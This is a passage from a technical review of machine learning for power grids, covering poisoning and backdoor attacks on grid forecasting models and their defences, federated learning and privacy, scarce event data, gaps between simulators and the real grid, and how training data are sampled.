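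A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning that leaves the model accurate until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in forecasts that distribution operators use for scheduling. The attacker must corrupt the training data, observe the forecasts and the resulting decisions, and later insert the trigger into live data. With clean inputs on a 33-bus network, the poisoned model's forecast error was 0.050, close to the untouched model's 0.046. With the trigger, the cost of economic dispatch averaged 18.5 percent above the optimum across four networks, compared with 1.3 percent for the untouched model. In a separate voltage-control task, the rate of voltage violations rose from 0.12 to 0.80 percent.

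In one example, the triggered forecast overestimated solar power. The resulting schedule left batteries short of charge for the evening, so the operator had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt car charging. The transformer tap and capacitor settings did not change, so an operator who watched only those would not have noticed the problem. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did barely better than chance at finding the poisoned data, with AUCs of about 0.50.

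A small drop in accuracy may be the only sign of a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) attacked a machine-learning fault locator for a simulated 123-bus feeder. They report that the attack succeeded with 10 percent of the training data poisoned, while average accuracy on clean inputs fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A utility could easily mistake that drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

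The amount of poisoned data matters less than where the false labels fall. In *Robust Industrial Cyber-Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings*, Kamoona, Koushkbaghi and colleagues (2026) relabelled a random share of the cyberattack examples used to retrain an attack detector. The data came from a laboratory power system, and each example was an attack, a natural disturbance or a quiet period. With clean labels, a conventional detector found 98 percent of attacks. It found 96 percent when a tenth of the attack labels were wrong, 56 percent when half were wrong and 31 percent when 60 percent were wrong.

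Simple arithmetic explains most of this pattern. If a share α of the attack labels is wrong and the errors divide evenly between the other two classes, "attack" remains the most common label for attack-like data as long as

1 − α > α/2

which holds up to α = 2/3. Errors concentrated on one type of attack could pass this limit for that type while remaining a small share of the data overall. Kamoona and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Paphitis and others on a 118-bus system, in which 10 to 20 percent of wrong labels already did significant harm to the targeted class and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. An average score can hide such damage.

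A model's structure can limit the damage from poisoned training data. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned the training data of three learned models for optimal power flow on a 200-bus grid. Two of them then proposed generator settings that violated the grid's constraints. The third enforces the constraints by construction, so its settings stayed feasible, but their average distance from the optimal cost rose from 3.8 to 11 percent. The attack changed load values by up to 75 percent in a set of only 200 examples, so these results probably overstate what a stealthy attacker could do.

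### Defences and their costs

Authenticated communication attaches a cryptographic code to each message, so the receiver can verify which device sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. Utilities must manage keys for thousands of devices, including old ones that may not support the method. Authentication cannot correct a device's wrong measurements. If an attacker falsifies the GPS signal, a PMU will send wrong phase angles with a valid code, just as it would after an accidental clock fault.

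Utilities that cannot secure every meter can start with the most influential ones. Errors of the form *Hc* escape the residual test, but an attacker who cannot alter the protected meters must also satisfy

Hₚc = 0

where *Hₚ* contains the rows of *H* for those meters. If the protected meters alone make the grid observable, the only solution is c = 0, so no falsification can shift the estimate without leaving some residual. (A small one may still hide in the noise.) Two protected line meters are enough for the triangle, but a 1,000-bus grid needs at least 999 under the same linear approximation. This also protects only the state estimate. The attacks by Tjhay and colleagues altered the controller's inputs directly, so the link from the estimator to the controller needs protection too.

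A cheaper approach is to protect only the readings that most easily change the controller's decisions. In the INESC TEC study, these were line flows and the load at substation 9. But the team identified these readings using the small shifts, which changed fewer than two decisions per 1,000 steps, and the trained adversary may have exploited other readings.

Independent sensors can expose a false reading if they use a different communication link. In the event-identification example, more than 90 of the 95 PMUs were still reporting correctly. Frequency falls after the loss of a power plant and rises after the loss of a load, so comparing the answers with those PMUs' frequency readings could have caught many of the reversed ones. Such checks require extra equipment, add some delay and cause false alarms when sensors disagree for reasons other than tampering.

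Adversarial training adds falsified examples with the correct labels to the training set. Bahwal found that it brought only a modest improvement. *A Single-Point Measurement Framework for Robust Cyber-Attack Diagnosis in Smart Microgrids* (2025) reports a 9.2 percent gain in accuracy under replay attacks, in which an attacker resends old readings. Adversarial training makes training take longer and protects mainly against attacks the developers anticipated. In Bahwal's simulations, a second classifier that looks for tampering did much better, cutting successful undetected attacks to under 0.1 percent. This classifier is also a learned model, so it needs testing against attackers who know about it.

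The basic defence for training data is a provenance record that shows where each reading and label came from, who changed it, and which model version used it. Without it, engineers may not know what to remove or which saved model predates the attack. In Haider and colleagues' simulation, returning the charging controller to a clean copy took two seconds, but they warn that utilities often discover attacks weeks or months later, when the copy may no longer exist. Long retention requires more storage and creates another sensitive archive to protect.

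Cryptographic signatures can show that a stored model or dataset has not changed since it was signed, but not that it was correct then. Kamoona and colleagues proposed training part of their detector once on verified data, signing that part, and retraining only the rest. They report that the detector collapsed when 60 percent of labels were wrong without this protection, and at 70 percent with it. They defined collapse as an F1 score below 0.5 for attacks, and at 60 percent the scores were 0.469 without protection and 0.503 with it, so the benefit is smaller than the delay suggests.

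### Confidentiality and federated learning

*A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) names two sets of rules that restrict data sharing: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data such as household consumption, and NERC's critical infrastructure standards in North America. Removing customers' names does not make voltage data safe to share. *Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* (Campbell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that voltages depend on both the loads and the network, so published voltages can let an outsider infer household consumption or reconstruct the lines.

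Federated learning lets several utilities train a shared model without pooling their data. As *Synergies between Federated Foundation Models and Smart Power Grids* (2025) describes, each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends the model's adjusted values to a central server. The server usually combines them in a weighted average,

w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

where *wₖ* are the values from participant *k*, *nₖ* is its number of training examples and *n* is the total. It then returns the average for another round.

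In federated learning, the raw readings stay with their owners, but the shared updates depend on those readings and can reveal information about them. In *Federated Spatiotemporal Graph Learning for Passive Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2025), for example, the only privacy protection is that data stay local. The system has neither secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, nor differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness. Campbell and colleagues note that federated learning with differential privacy protects customer loads but gives no formal protection to the network's topology.

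Federated learning also lets any participant corrupt the shared model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a general survey, describes how insiders can poison their local data or manipulate the updates they send. The server cannot inspect the data behind an update. Suppose five utilities send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0 for one of the model's values. The average is 2.0, about twice what four of them sent, while the median is 1.0.

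Using the median would limit the damage, but the fifth utility may be honest and simply have far more solar power than the others. Such differences are normal. Rahman and Moriano (2025) say in *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning* that uneven data across smart meters already make existing federated methods less efficient. A server that discards unusual updates may therefore discard the only information about unusual conditions. Secure aggregation makes the decision harder because it hides the individual updates that the server would need to compare.

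Repairing a poisoned model similarly conflicts with privacy. Haider and colleagues suggest that the server's audit logs could supply the poisoned examples, since they would record participants' updates and the associated data. But federated learning is meant to keep that data off the server. Participants would have to keep their own logs, and a malicious one could falsify them. Haider and colleagues tested their method on individual controllers and left federated training to future work.

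Utilities can instead publish synthetic data. Campbell and colleagues fit a statistical model to real customer loads, add calibrated noise to it, draw artificial loads from it, and calculate the resulting voltages on the true network. Their guarantee is differential privacy, which requires that for any two neighbouring inputs *D* and *D′* and any set of possible outputs *S*,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

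where *M* is the release procedure. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one input as under the other. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. They prove that the randomness in the artificial loads also protects the network's parameters, so the voltages need no extra noise and still obey the power-flow equations. For the network, "neighbouring" means different by less than a chosen amount. The guarantee can therefore hide whether a particular line is in service, but not necessarily the overall layout.

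Developers could train models on such data without seeing any customer's records. However, the data can only be as realistic as the load model, and the calculated voltages contain no clock errors, gaps or mislabelled switches.

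## Too few real faults, and simulators that differ from the grid

Even with perfect sensors and secure archives, developers would lack examples of the situations in which a controller matters most. Serious events (Category 2 or higher) typically occur less than once a year in the western North American grid, according to the *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* from WECC, which oversees that grid's reliability. Minor disturbances are common. Fingrid's *Nordic and Baltic Grid Disturbance Statistics 2024* (2025) lists 1,176 disturbances in one year, and the ten-year average is 1,560. Archives therefore contain many short circuits that relays cleared in a fraction of a second, and very few examples of a grid close to collapse.

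### Incomplete logs and outdated records

Training a supervised model also requires a label for each recorded event. *Big Data Analysis of Synchrophasor Data* (Biswas, Follum and colleagues, 2022) summarises the experience of eight research teams that received the PMU collection and the utilities' event logs from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Two commercial programs found thousands of disturbances in the two years of data, many of them missing from the logs. The logged start times were imprecise, because utilities usually need only the approximate time, and most teams' models did poorly until the teams corrected the times. Labelling requires engineers who can recognise the events, so it cannot be crowd-sourced like photo labelling. *Learning-Based Real-Time Event Identification Using Rich Real PMU Data* (2020) describes a log in which 634 of the 6,767 entries had no event type.

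Poor labels can also make a model look better than it is. One of the eight teams classified events using only the minute of data before each one, and its classifier did only slightly worse than with data from the event itself. Late logged times would explain this more simply than early warning signs, because some of the "before" windows would then have contained the event. Grid data can't show that lightning will strike a minute later, for example. Biswas and colleagues list the result among those that need further validation.

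Many published classifiers rely on very few events. *Generative Modeling and Decision Fusion for Unknown Event Detection and Classification* (2025) cites earlier work that used 32 and 57 labelled events. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), which adapts a model built for fusion plasma, tried a public library of only 30 real PMU events. Splitting those events into five groups for testing leaves about six in each, too few to set an alarm threshold reliably.

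Old records become less useful as the grid changes. Suppose line 1–2 of the triangle tripped last year while 90 MW was flowing from bus 1 to bus 3. Line 1–3 then carried all 90 MW, above its 50 MW limit, and the case was correctly labeled an overload in the archive. The utility has since built a second, identical line beside line 1–3. After the same trip today, the two parallel lines would carry 45 MW each, within their limits, but a controller trained on the old record would move generation unnecessarily.

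### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of serious events, raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of normal windows, and runs every five minutes. A year has 105,120 such windows. If five of them contain a real event, the share of alarms that are true is

P(event | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)) = 4.95 / (4.95 + 105.1) ≈ 4.5%

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the share of windows that contain an event. Operators would get about two false alarms a week and a true one every ten weeks. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only one false alarm per 21,000 normal windows. Requiring two detectors to agree would cut the 105 false alarms to about 0.1 a year if their errors were independent, but detectors that share sensors tend to fail together.

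Overall accuracy hides the problem completely. A program that never raises an alarm is right in 99.995 percent of these windows.

When events are rare, it is also hard to prove that a detector works well. If a detector catches all five events in its first year, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is above 99 percent requires about 300 events without a miss. At five events a year, that would take sixty years, and the grid would change during that time.

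### Substitutes for experiments

A controller that learns by trial and error could in principle create its own examples on the live grid. The 10,000 episodes that Shi and Wang's first controller needed would take only 35 days at one every five minutes. The obstacle is the harm to customers, since the most informative experiments would bring the grid close to failure. Even a planned test of a single power plant is expensive. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) reports an estimate that taking one nuclear plant offline for such a test could have cost $100,000 to $700,000 in lost revenue.

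Developers therefore rely mostly on simulation. *Review of Learning-Assisted Power System Optimization* (Ruan, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) gives confidentiality as one reason, since very few real datasets are public. A simulator can produce any number of perfectly labelled faults, but someone must choose which ones to simulate, and realistic measurements are harder to produce. *Power System Event Identification based on Deep Neural Network with Information Loading* (2020) calls it extremely difficult to generate large volumes of noisy PMU data whose correlations across time and place resemble those of real events.

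Synthetic data can also come from a model trained on real recordings. One of the eight teams published almost 1,000 artificial events made this way. Researchers without access to utility data can use these events to compare their methods, but a generator trained on ordinary faults has no information about how a regional collapse unfolds. The same limit applies to data augmentation, which Ruan and colleagues suggest for scarce data. Stretching or slightly disturbing a recorded event produces more variations of that event but no new kinds of event.

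Methods that need few labels make more real data usable. *A Semi-Supervised Approach for Power System Event Identification* (2023) used a small number of labelled events to infer the labels of similar unlabelled ones, which markedly improved identification. The test used simulated events on a synthetic 500-bus grid, without the messy logs that make the method attractive.

Developers can also train a model on data from another grid. Two of the eight teams trained event classifiers on one US interconnection and moved them to another without a significant loss of accuracy. This is plausible for recognising events, because losing a power plant lowers the frequency on any grid. Control models will probably transfer less easily, because the effect of opening a line depends on the lines around it. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (April 2025) found that nobody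 had yet explored transfer learning for reinforcement-learning control of power networks.

### Learning protection from a fixed archive

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on stored data, without letting it experiment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues, September 2026) applied it to a simulated medium-voltage grid with 14 buses and 15 line segments. The archive held 4,507 half-second episodes, of which 4,353 contained a fault and only 154 a harmless event such as switching. At each time step the controller could trip one of the 15 lines or wait. It earned 5 points for a correct trip or for waiting through a harmless event, and lost 100 points for tripping the wrong line, or any line when there was no fault.

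Ordinary Q-learning is risky in this setting. If the program overestimates the value of an action that is missing from the archive, it cannot try the action and find out. Conservative Q-learning counters this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

α × [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_D) ]

Here *a_D* is the action in the archive and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest value of any action, so the penalty is small only when the archived action clearly has the highest value.

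In 210 of 214 test faults, the main version tripped the correct line first, usually within one time step of 0.1 milliseconds. It also tripped a line in 8 of the 11 harmless test events. With so few events, the true rate of false trips could be anywhere from 43 to 90 percent, but even 43 percent would be unacceptable in a relay.

The usual step-by-step score barely showed this, even though one wrong step is enough to disconnect customers. The false-positive rate was only 2.05 percent because about three quarters of the steps in the calculation came from the quiet periods before faults, when the controller never tripped. All the errors came from the 11 harmless episodes, where the rate was about 8 percent of steps.

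The industry's standard measure, the misoperation rate, would hide it too. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines this rate as misoperations divided by all operations of protection systems. WECC's rate for the last quarter of 2025 was 4.3 percent. In the test, nine of the learned controller's 219 first trips were wrong, or 4.1 percent. That is close to WECC's rate only because the test set had 19 faults for every harmless event. If the proportions were reversed, as is more likely on a feeder with routine switching, more than 90 percent of the controller's trips would be wrong.

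Changing the penalty for unnecessary trips from 100 points to 10 or 200 made no difference to any prediction. The team had added examples of tripping the wrong line during a fault, but none of tripping a line when there was no fault, so the training program never applied this penalty. This could probably be fixed by adding the missing examples, because the correct reward for such a trip is known without another simulation.

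A deeper limitation is that the recorded currents do not respond to the controller. On a real grid, a trip would shift power to other lines, but the next entry in the archive is the same whatever the controller did. This matters more for a congestion controller, whose task is to change the flows, than for a relay's first trip, which is close to a classification problem. Oelhaf and colleagues conclude that the method needs an interactive environment and much broader tests before anyone considers it for practical protection.

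Choosing the best version was difficult because the one with the highest F1 score, 0.974, tripped the wrong line first in 15 faults, while the main version did so in one fault.

### August 1996: a stable model of an unstable grid

An interactive simulator responds to actions, but its response may be wrong. On 10 August 1996, the western North American grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. A heavily loaded line in the Pacific Northwest had sagged close to a tree and tripped. About five minutes later, two more lines failed and thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip one after another. Power then swung between the north and south of the grid in growing oscillations, and 75 seconds after the first McNary trip, the main link to California disconnected.

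Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the region's transmission, replayed the sequence in a simulator (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999, *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*). They first used the standard database, which the region's utilities had assembled from their own data. In the simulation, the oscillations died away and the grid stayed stable.

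The difference came down to damping. If ζ is the damping ratio, each swing of an oscillation is

exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

times as large as the one before. The recordings gave ζ = −7.62 percent shortly before the break-up, so each swing was about 62 percent larger than the last. In the standard model ζ was positive.

The database left out automatic generation control, which had put more load on lines that were already stressed, and voltage controls at several hydroelectric plants. It also oversimplified a direct-current link to California that was involved in the real oscillations. Large steam turbines in the model raised their output as soon as frequency fell, whereas real ones could take minutes, and the model did not represent the motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps. After these errors and omissions were corrected, the simulated damping before the break-up was −6.35 percent.

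This close match shows that the added mechanisms can explain the collapse. It is weaker evidence that the new model would predict the next one, because the engineers adjusted the loads last, to improve the fit to this event. The original database is more worrying for a learned controller, because training on it would have rewarded the controller for operating the grid in a state that was about to fail, and a test in the same simulator would not have revealed the problem.

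Regulators responded by requiring tests of power plants in the west. Yet Silverstein and colleagues reported in 2014 that, in Bonneville's experience, 60 to 70 percent of the models supplied by plant owners did not accurately predict how the plants behaved in real disturbances.

### Inverter settings that nobody has on file

Solar plants, batteries and most new wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose response to a disturbance depends largely on software settings. A model with the wrong settings can therefore wrongly predict whether a plant stays connected. NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* (2025) reports ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly reduced output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. NERC's own studies could not reproduce the plants' behavior, according to its *Level 3 Alert Essential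 Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025).

NERC asked owners for the settings installed in the field at 150 plants and compared them with the models that planners use. The table gives the share of plants whose values matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Field and model of the whole interconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Response to frequency on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
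| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage mode starts | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage mode starts | 52% | 37% |

The model data that owners entered for the start of low-voltage mode matched their own model files in 93 percent of cases. But both disagreed with the plant, so checking one against the other would have missed the error. These percentages count mismatches of any size, and some of the "field" values may themselves be wrong. Many owners did not have the data at hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form.

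In the triangle network, a controller moves 30 MW of generation from bus 1 to a battery at bus 2, which lowers the flow on line 1–3 from 60 to 50 MW. In the simulator, the battery stays connected through a brief voltage dip. If the real inverter shuts down during the dip and the generator at bus 1 makes up the loss, the flow on the line returns to 60 MW.

### A learned controller in a real factory

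Few studies compare the same learned controller in a calibrated simulator and on the real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such test at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The controller ran a heating network with a boiler, heat storage and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. Every three minutes it selected which equipment to run, and the older rule-based controller took over whenever the storage temperature left its permitted range.

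| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real plant, rules | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply-temperature deviation (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The simulation covered 90 days. The real test lasted only three, and the two controllers started it under different conditions. The small difference in real operating cost could easily be chance, but the threefold difference in supply temperature is harder to attribute to chance. These results come from a factory heating system, not a public power grid, so they don't directly show how large the gap would be on a grid.

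The team had calibrated the simulator to measurements, and over two days its total electricity and gas use differed from the real values by 6 and 5 percent. It also predicted the rule-based controller's cost and temperature deviation fairly well. Its large errors were for the learned controller, which ran the plant differently. That controller often switched the storage between charging and discharging, and it never used the second heat-and-power unit. A simulator that is accurate for the usual way of running a plant may be inaccurate for a new one. Training can make this worse, because it favours actions the simulator overvalues. Lademann and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but several calibrated parameters were at the edge of their allowed range, which they take as a sign of unresolved model or measurement errors.

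### Training on many versions of the grid

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's parameters at the start of every training episode, so the controller has to work on many slightly different grids. Suppose the reactance of line 1–3 is *k* times that of the other two lines and nobody knows *k* exactly. If the controller moves *y* MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2, the line carries

f₁₃ = (180 − y) / (2 + k)

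A shift of 30 MW brings the flow down to 50 MW if *k* = 1, but only to 53.6 MW, an overload, if *k* = 0.8. A controller trained on values of *k* from 0.8 to 1.2, with a heavy penalty for overloads, would learn to shift 40 MW every time. That is safe across the range, but 10 MW more than necessary if the database was right and 20 MW more if *k* is 1.2.

Results from other fields are similar. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that wide randomisation makes learning harder and tends to produce overly conservative controllers. In tests on a simple robot, *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025) found that randomisation alone increased the mismatch near the nominal parameters. But *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) cites two teams that used randomisation to move controllers from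 simulation to real particle accelerators with little or no retraining. The known theoretical bounds on the gap offer limited reassurance because, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), they assume a finite set of actions. That assumption holds for line switching but not for continuously adjustable generator set points.

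Domain randomisation can vary only what the simulator contains. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) says it can reduce every kind of gap between simulator and reality, which is too optimistic for grids. Varying *k* would never teach the controller that the battery at bus 2 might shut down, and varying the numbers in the 1996 database would not have added the missing generation control. Randomisation suits wrong parameter values, such as those in the German curtailment study, where wrong line parameters caused far more violations under Hoppe and colleagues' controller than measurement noise did.

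### Calibration and physics-informed training

Calibrating the simulator narrows the uncertainty, so the controller doesn't have to be trained for all of it. In the triangle, a meter reading of 64 MW on line 1–3 before any shift implies that *k* is about 0.8, so the controller can shift the 40 MW that this grid needs. Bonneville calibrated power plant models by feeding them PMU recordings of real disturbances and adjusting the parameters until the responses matched. For one nuclear plant, it used four disturbances to build the model and ten later ones to verify and recalibrate it. Testing on later events is a much better check than fitting the same event again. A mismatch can also mean that the plant is at fault. In 2009, the generators at the Grand Coulee dam did not respond to an oscillation as their model predicted because a stabiliser was not working.

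Calibrating a simulator depends on the same scarce disturbances as training. Engineers can learn little from a mild event about settings that matter only in a severe one, such as the voltage at which an inverter shuts down. The calibration also goes out of date when someone changes a setting.

Physics-informed training builds known equations into the learning process. A common form minimises

(prediction error)² + λ × (violation of the power-flow equations)²

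where λ sets how much the equations count. The model then needs fewer examples, because it does not have to learn from data that power entering a bus must also leave it. Ruan and colleagues describe a neural network of this general kind that greatly sped up power-flow calculations under uncertainty.

The equations are accurate only if the grid model that supplies their parameters is accurate. If line 1–2 is open but recorded as closed, the second term is zero for flows of 30, 30 and 60 MW and large for the true flows of 0, 0 and 90 MW. Training would then push the model away from the correct answer. A penalty based only on the balance of power at each bus would be zero for both sets of flows. This penalty is safer, because the balance holds whatever the reactances and switch positions are, but the model must then learn from data how the power divides between the lines.

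## Why simulated training data cover only a small part of what can happen

Even a simulator that matched the real grid exactly could generate only a tiny sample of the situations that may arise. Developers have to choose which ones to simulate, and that choice largely determines what a model learns.

### Counting the cases

The IEEE 118-bus grid, a standard test network, has 186 branches (lines and transformers), so there are 186 possible single outages, 17,205 pairs and 1,055,240 triples. Some outages split the grid or leave the power-flow equations without a solution, and developers often remove them from the data. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026) did this on a 57-bus grid and kept 79 of 80 single outages. However, an outage without a solution may be a collapse, which a security model would need to recognise.

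Outages alone are manageable. At one millisecond per power flow, a computer could test every triple at one operating point in about 18 minutes. Loads are the bigger problem. The version of the grid that Hassani, Hallaji and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From High-Dimensional Cyber-Physical Data Streams for Diagnosing Faults in Smart Grids*, used has 91 loads. If each can only be low, medium or high, there are

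3⁹¹ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴³

combinations, and the same computer would need nearly 10³³ years. A version with 99 loads would have 1.7 × 10⁴⁷. Each combination can also occur with different outages, switch positions, generator outputs and weather.

Existing datasets are tiny by comparison. The *PFΔ* benchmark (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) has 159,600 cases for the 118-bus grid. Even if every case involved a pair of branch outages, there would be only about nine operating points for each pair. Computing time limits how much larger such datasets can get. PGLearn, a library of grid data, took 1,245 days of processor-core time to generate, according to *GENCO* (2026).

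### What random sampling misses

Researchers usually generate training data by starting from a normal set of loads, changing each one at random and keeping the cases that a solver can solve. *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (2025), which describes this as the common approach, varied each load by up to 50 percent. Many of the random cases yield no valid solution, so the computing time spent on them produces no training examples.

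Most of the remaining cases are far from the boundary between secure and insecure operation. In *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025), only 2.8 percent of evenly spread samples on a 39-bus grid and 3.5 percent on a 162-bus grid fell in a narrow zone around that boundary.

Independent sampling also removes the correlations between loads. On a hot afternoon, air conditioners run everywhere and most loads rise together. If a program draws *N* similar loads independently, their highs and lows largely cancel, and the relative spread of the total is only

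s / √N

where *s* is the relative spread of a single load. A load drawn evenly from within 20 percent of normal has a standard deviation of 11.5 percent. With 91 equal loads, the total has a standard deviation of just 1.2 percent. An afternoon with 10 percent more demand than normal is then more than eight standard deviations away and will practically never appear in the data. The problem gets worse on larger grids, where *N* is larger.

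### A high score and a wrong limit

In the three-bus triangle, the generator at bus 1 supplies the load at bus 3, and two thirds of the power flows over line 1–3. The line reaches its 50 MW limit when the load is 75 MW. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on loads spread evenly from 0 to 150 MW, and it learns a load limit of 78 MW instead of 75 MW. It is wrong only for loads between 75 and 78 MW, so its accuracy is 98 percent on a test set drawn the same way.

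Now suppose the real load stays between 70 and 80 MW, because the line is expensive and the operator uses as much of it as possible. The same classifier is wrong 30 percent of the time, and every error is an overload that it classifies as secure. More test cases from the original range would only confirm the 98 percent. *Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) warns that a test score predicts performance only if the test data resemble the conditions of use.

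### Searching for the limit

Giraud and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark built a data generator that searches for operating points near the limit of secure operation. They call an operating point secure if it stays within all voltage, line and generator limits and its least damped oscillation has a damping ratio of at least 3 percent. (The ratio was negative before the 1996 break-up.) The program targets points with damping ratios between 2.75 and 3.25 percent.

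1. It narrows the ranges of the inputs. It calculates the lowest and highest possible values under a relaxed version of the power-flow equations, which allows every real solution and some impossible ones.
2. It cuts away regions without a solution. It draws a random point *x̂* and finds the closest point *x\** that satisfies the relaxed equations. If the two differ, every point *x* with (x\* − x̂)ᵀ(x − x\*) < 0 is impossible too, because the relaxed region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. One calculation can therefore rule out a large region.
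3. It draws 4,000 starting points from what is left and solves the exact power flow for each. If a point breaks a limit, the program also finds the nearest one that does not.
4. It walks from the starting points towards the 3 percent limit. At each step it changes generator outputs slightly to see how the damping responds, then moves in the direction that closes the gap, with smaller steps as it gets near. Once inside the target zone, it saves the points it passes and their neighbours.
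5. It repairs the results. The walk changes only the generators' active power, so many saved points slightly violate voltage or reactive-power limits. The program finds the nearest valid point for each and recalculates the damping.

The target zone contained 85 percent of the resulting points on the 39-bus grid and 79 percent on the 162-bus grid. The team then trained small decision trees on 10,000 points from each of three methods. The third method, importance sampling, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the few evenly spread samples that fell near the limit and draws more points from it. The table gives F1 scores on the 162-bus grid, and its last column covers only damping ratios between 2.9 and 3.1 percent.

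| Training data | Evenly spread test set | Importance-sampling test set | Boundary-focused test set | Closest to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Importance sampling | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Boundary-focused | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The tree trained on evenly spread data was nearly perfect on an evenly spread test set but useless close to the limit. The tree trained mostly on points near the limit did no worse on the evenly spread test set.

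The new method's score of 0.72 is somewhat inflated, because the same generator produced the points in the last column. It is also not high, since a program that always answers "secure" would get 0.67 if half of those points are secure.

The balance between secure and insecure points in the training data mattered about as much as how close the points were to the limit. In a separate experiment on the 162-bus grid, a tree trained on an unbalanced, boundary-focused set scored 0.59 on the points closest to the limit, while one trained on a balanced set scored 0.85. The experiments left out line outages and renewable generation, and the larger grid had only 12 generators. Each outage moves the limit, so a full search would have to cover many limits.

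Stiasny and colleagues reduce the work by using the network itself to choose which points to simulate. They stop training partway, run the half-trained network on about a million random points, and keep those it predicts are near the limit. This takes little computing time because the network is much faster than the simulator. The simulator then calculates the correct answers for some of these points, and training continues with them. But if the network wrongly classifies a dangerous region as safe, this method will not select points there. A second procedure reduces this risk by using optimisation to check whole regions of the network's inputs.

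### Measuring the quality of a dataset

Research on learned optimal power flow had no agreed way to compare datasets until Baù, Perbellini and Grillo (2025), in *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning*, proposed three criteria. One is how widely each variable spreads over its range. They divide the range into *B* equal bins, usually 100, and calculate

Q₁ = −Σ_b π_b log₂ π_b / log₂ B

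where π_b is the share of cases in bin *b*. A generator that always produces the same output scores 0, and one that uses its whole range evenly scores 1. The next criterion, Q₂, compares cases in pairs and measures how many variables differ in whether they are at a limit. Q₃ measures how often variables reach their limits at all, since a model can hardly learn a limit that never matters in its training data.

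The comparison covered nine grids with 30 to 4,661 buses and 10,000 cases per dataset. The table gives the results for the 118-bus grid as percentages. Q₁ refers to generator output, and Q₃ to voltages and line flows. HEDGeOPF is the team's own method.

| Dataset or method | How it chooses loads | Q₁, generator output | Q₃, voltage | Q₃, line flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPFData | Independently, within 20% of normal | 10.8 | – | – |
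| Uniform sampling | Independently, within 100% | 18.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| OPFLearn | Evenly within a region it keeps trimming | 19.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| RAMBO | To make each case as different as possible | 21.7 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| HEDGeOPF | Evenly across total demand | 24.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Generator output scores low because optimal power flow runs cheap generators at full output and expensive ones at their minimum, so only the few in between respond to a change in demand. If total demand hardly varies, the same few respond every time. On the five largest grids, at least 80 percent of generators in the OPFData-style datasets had almost constant output. A neural network can predict those outputs by memorising one number for each generator.

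HEDGeOPF fixes much of this by first choosing a total demand and then choosing loads that add up to it. RAMBO still covers the limits better, but it took 92 seconds per case on the 118-bus grid, while HEDGeOPF took 0.8 seconds. Solving 10,000 cases one after another would take almost 11 days with RAMBO and a little over two hours with HEDGeOPF.

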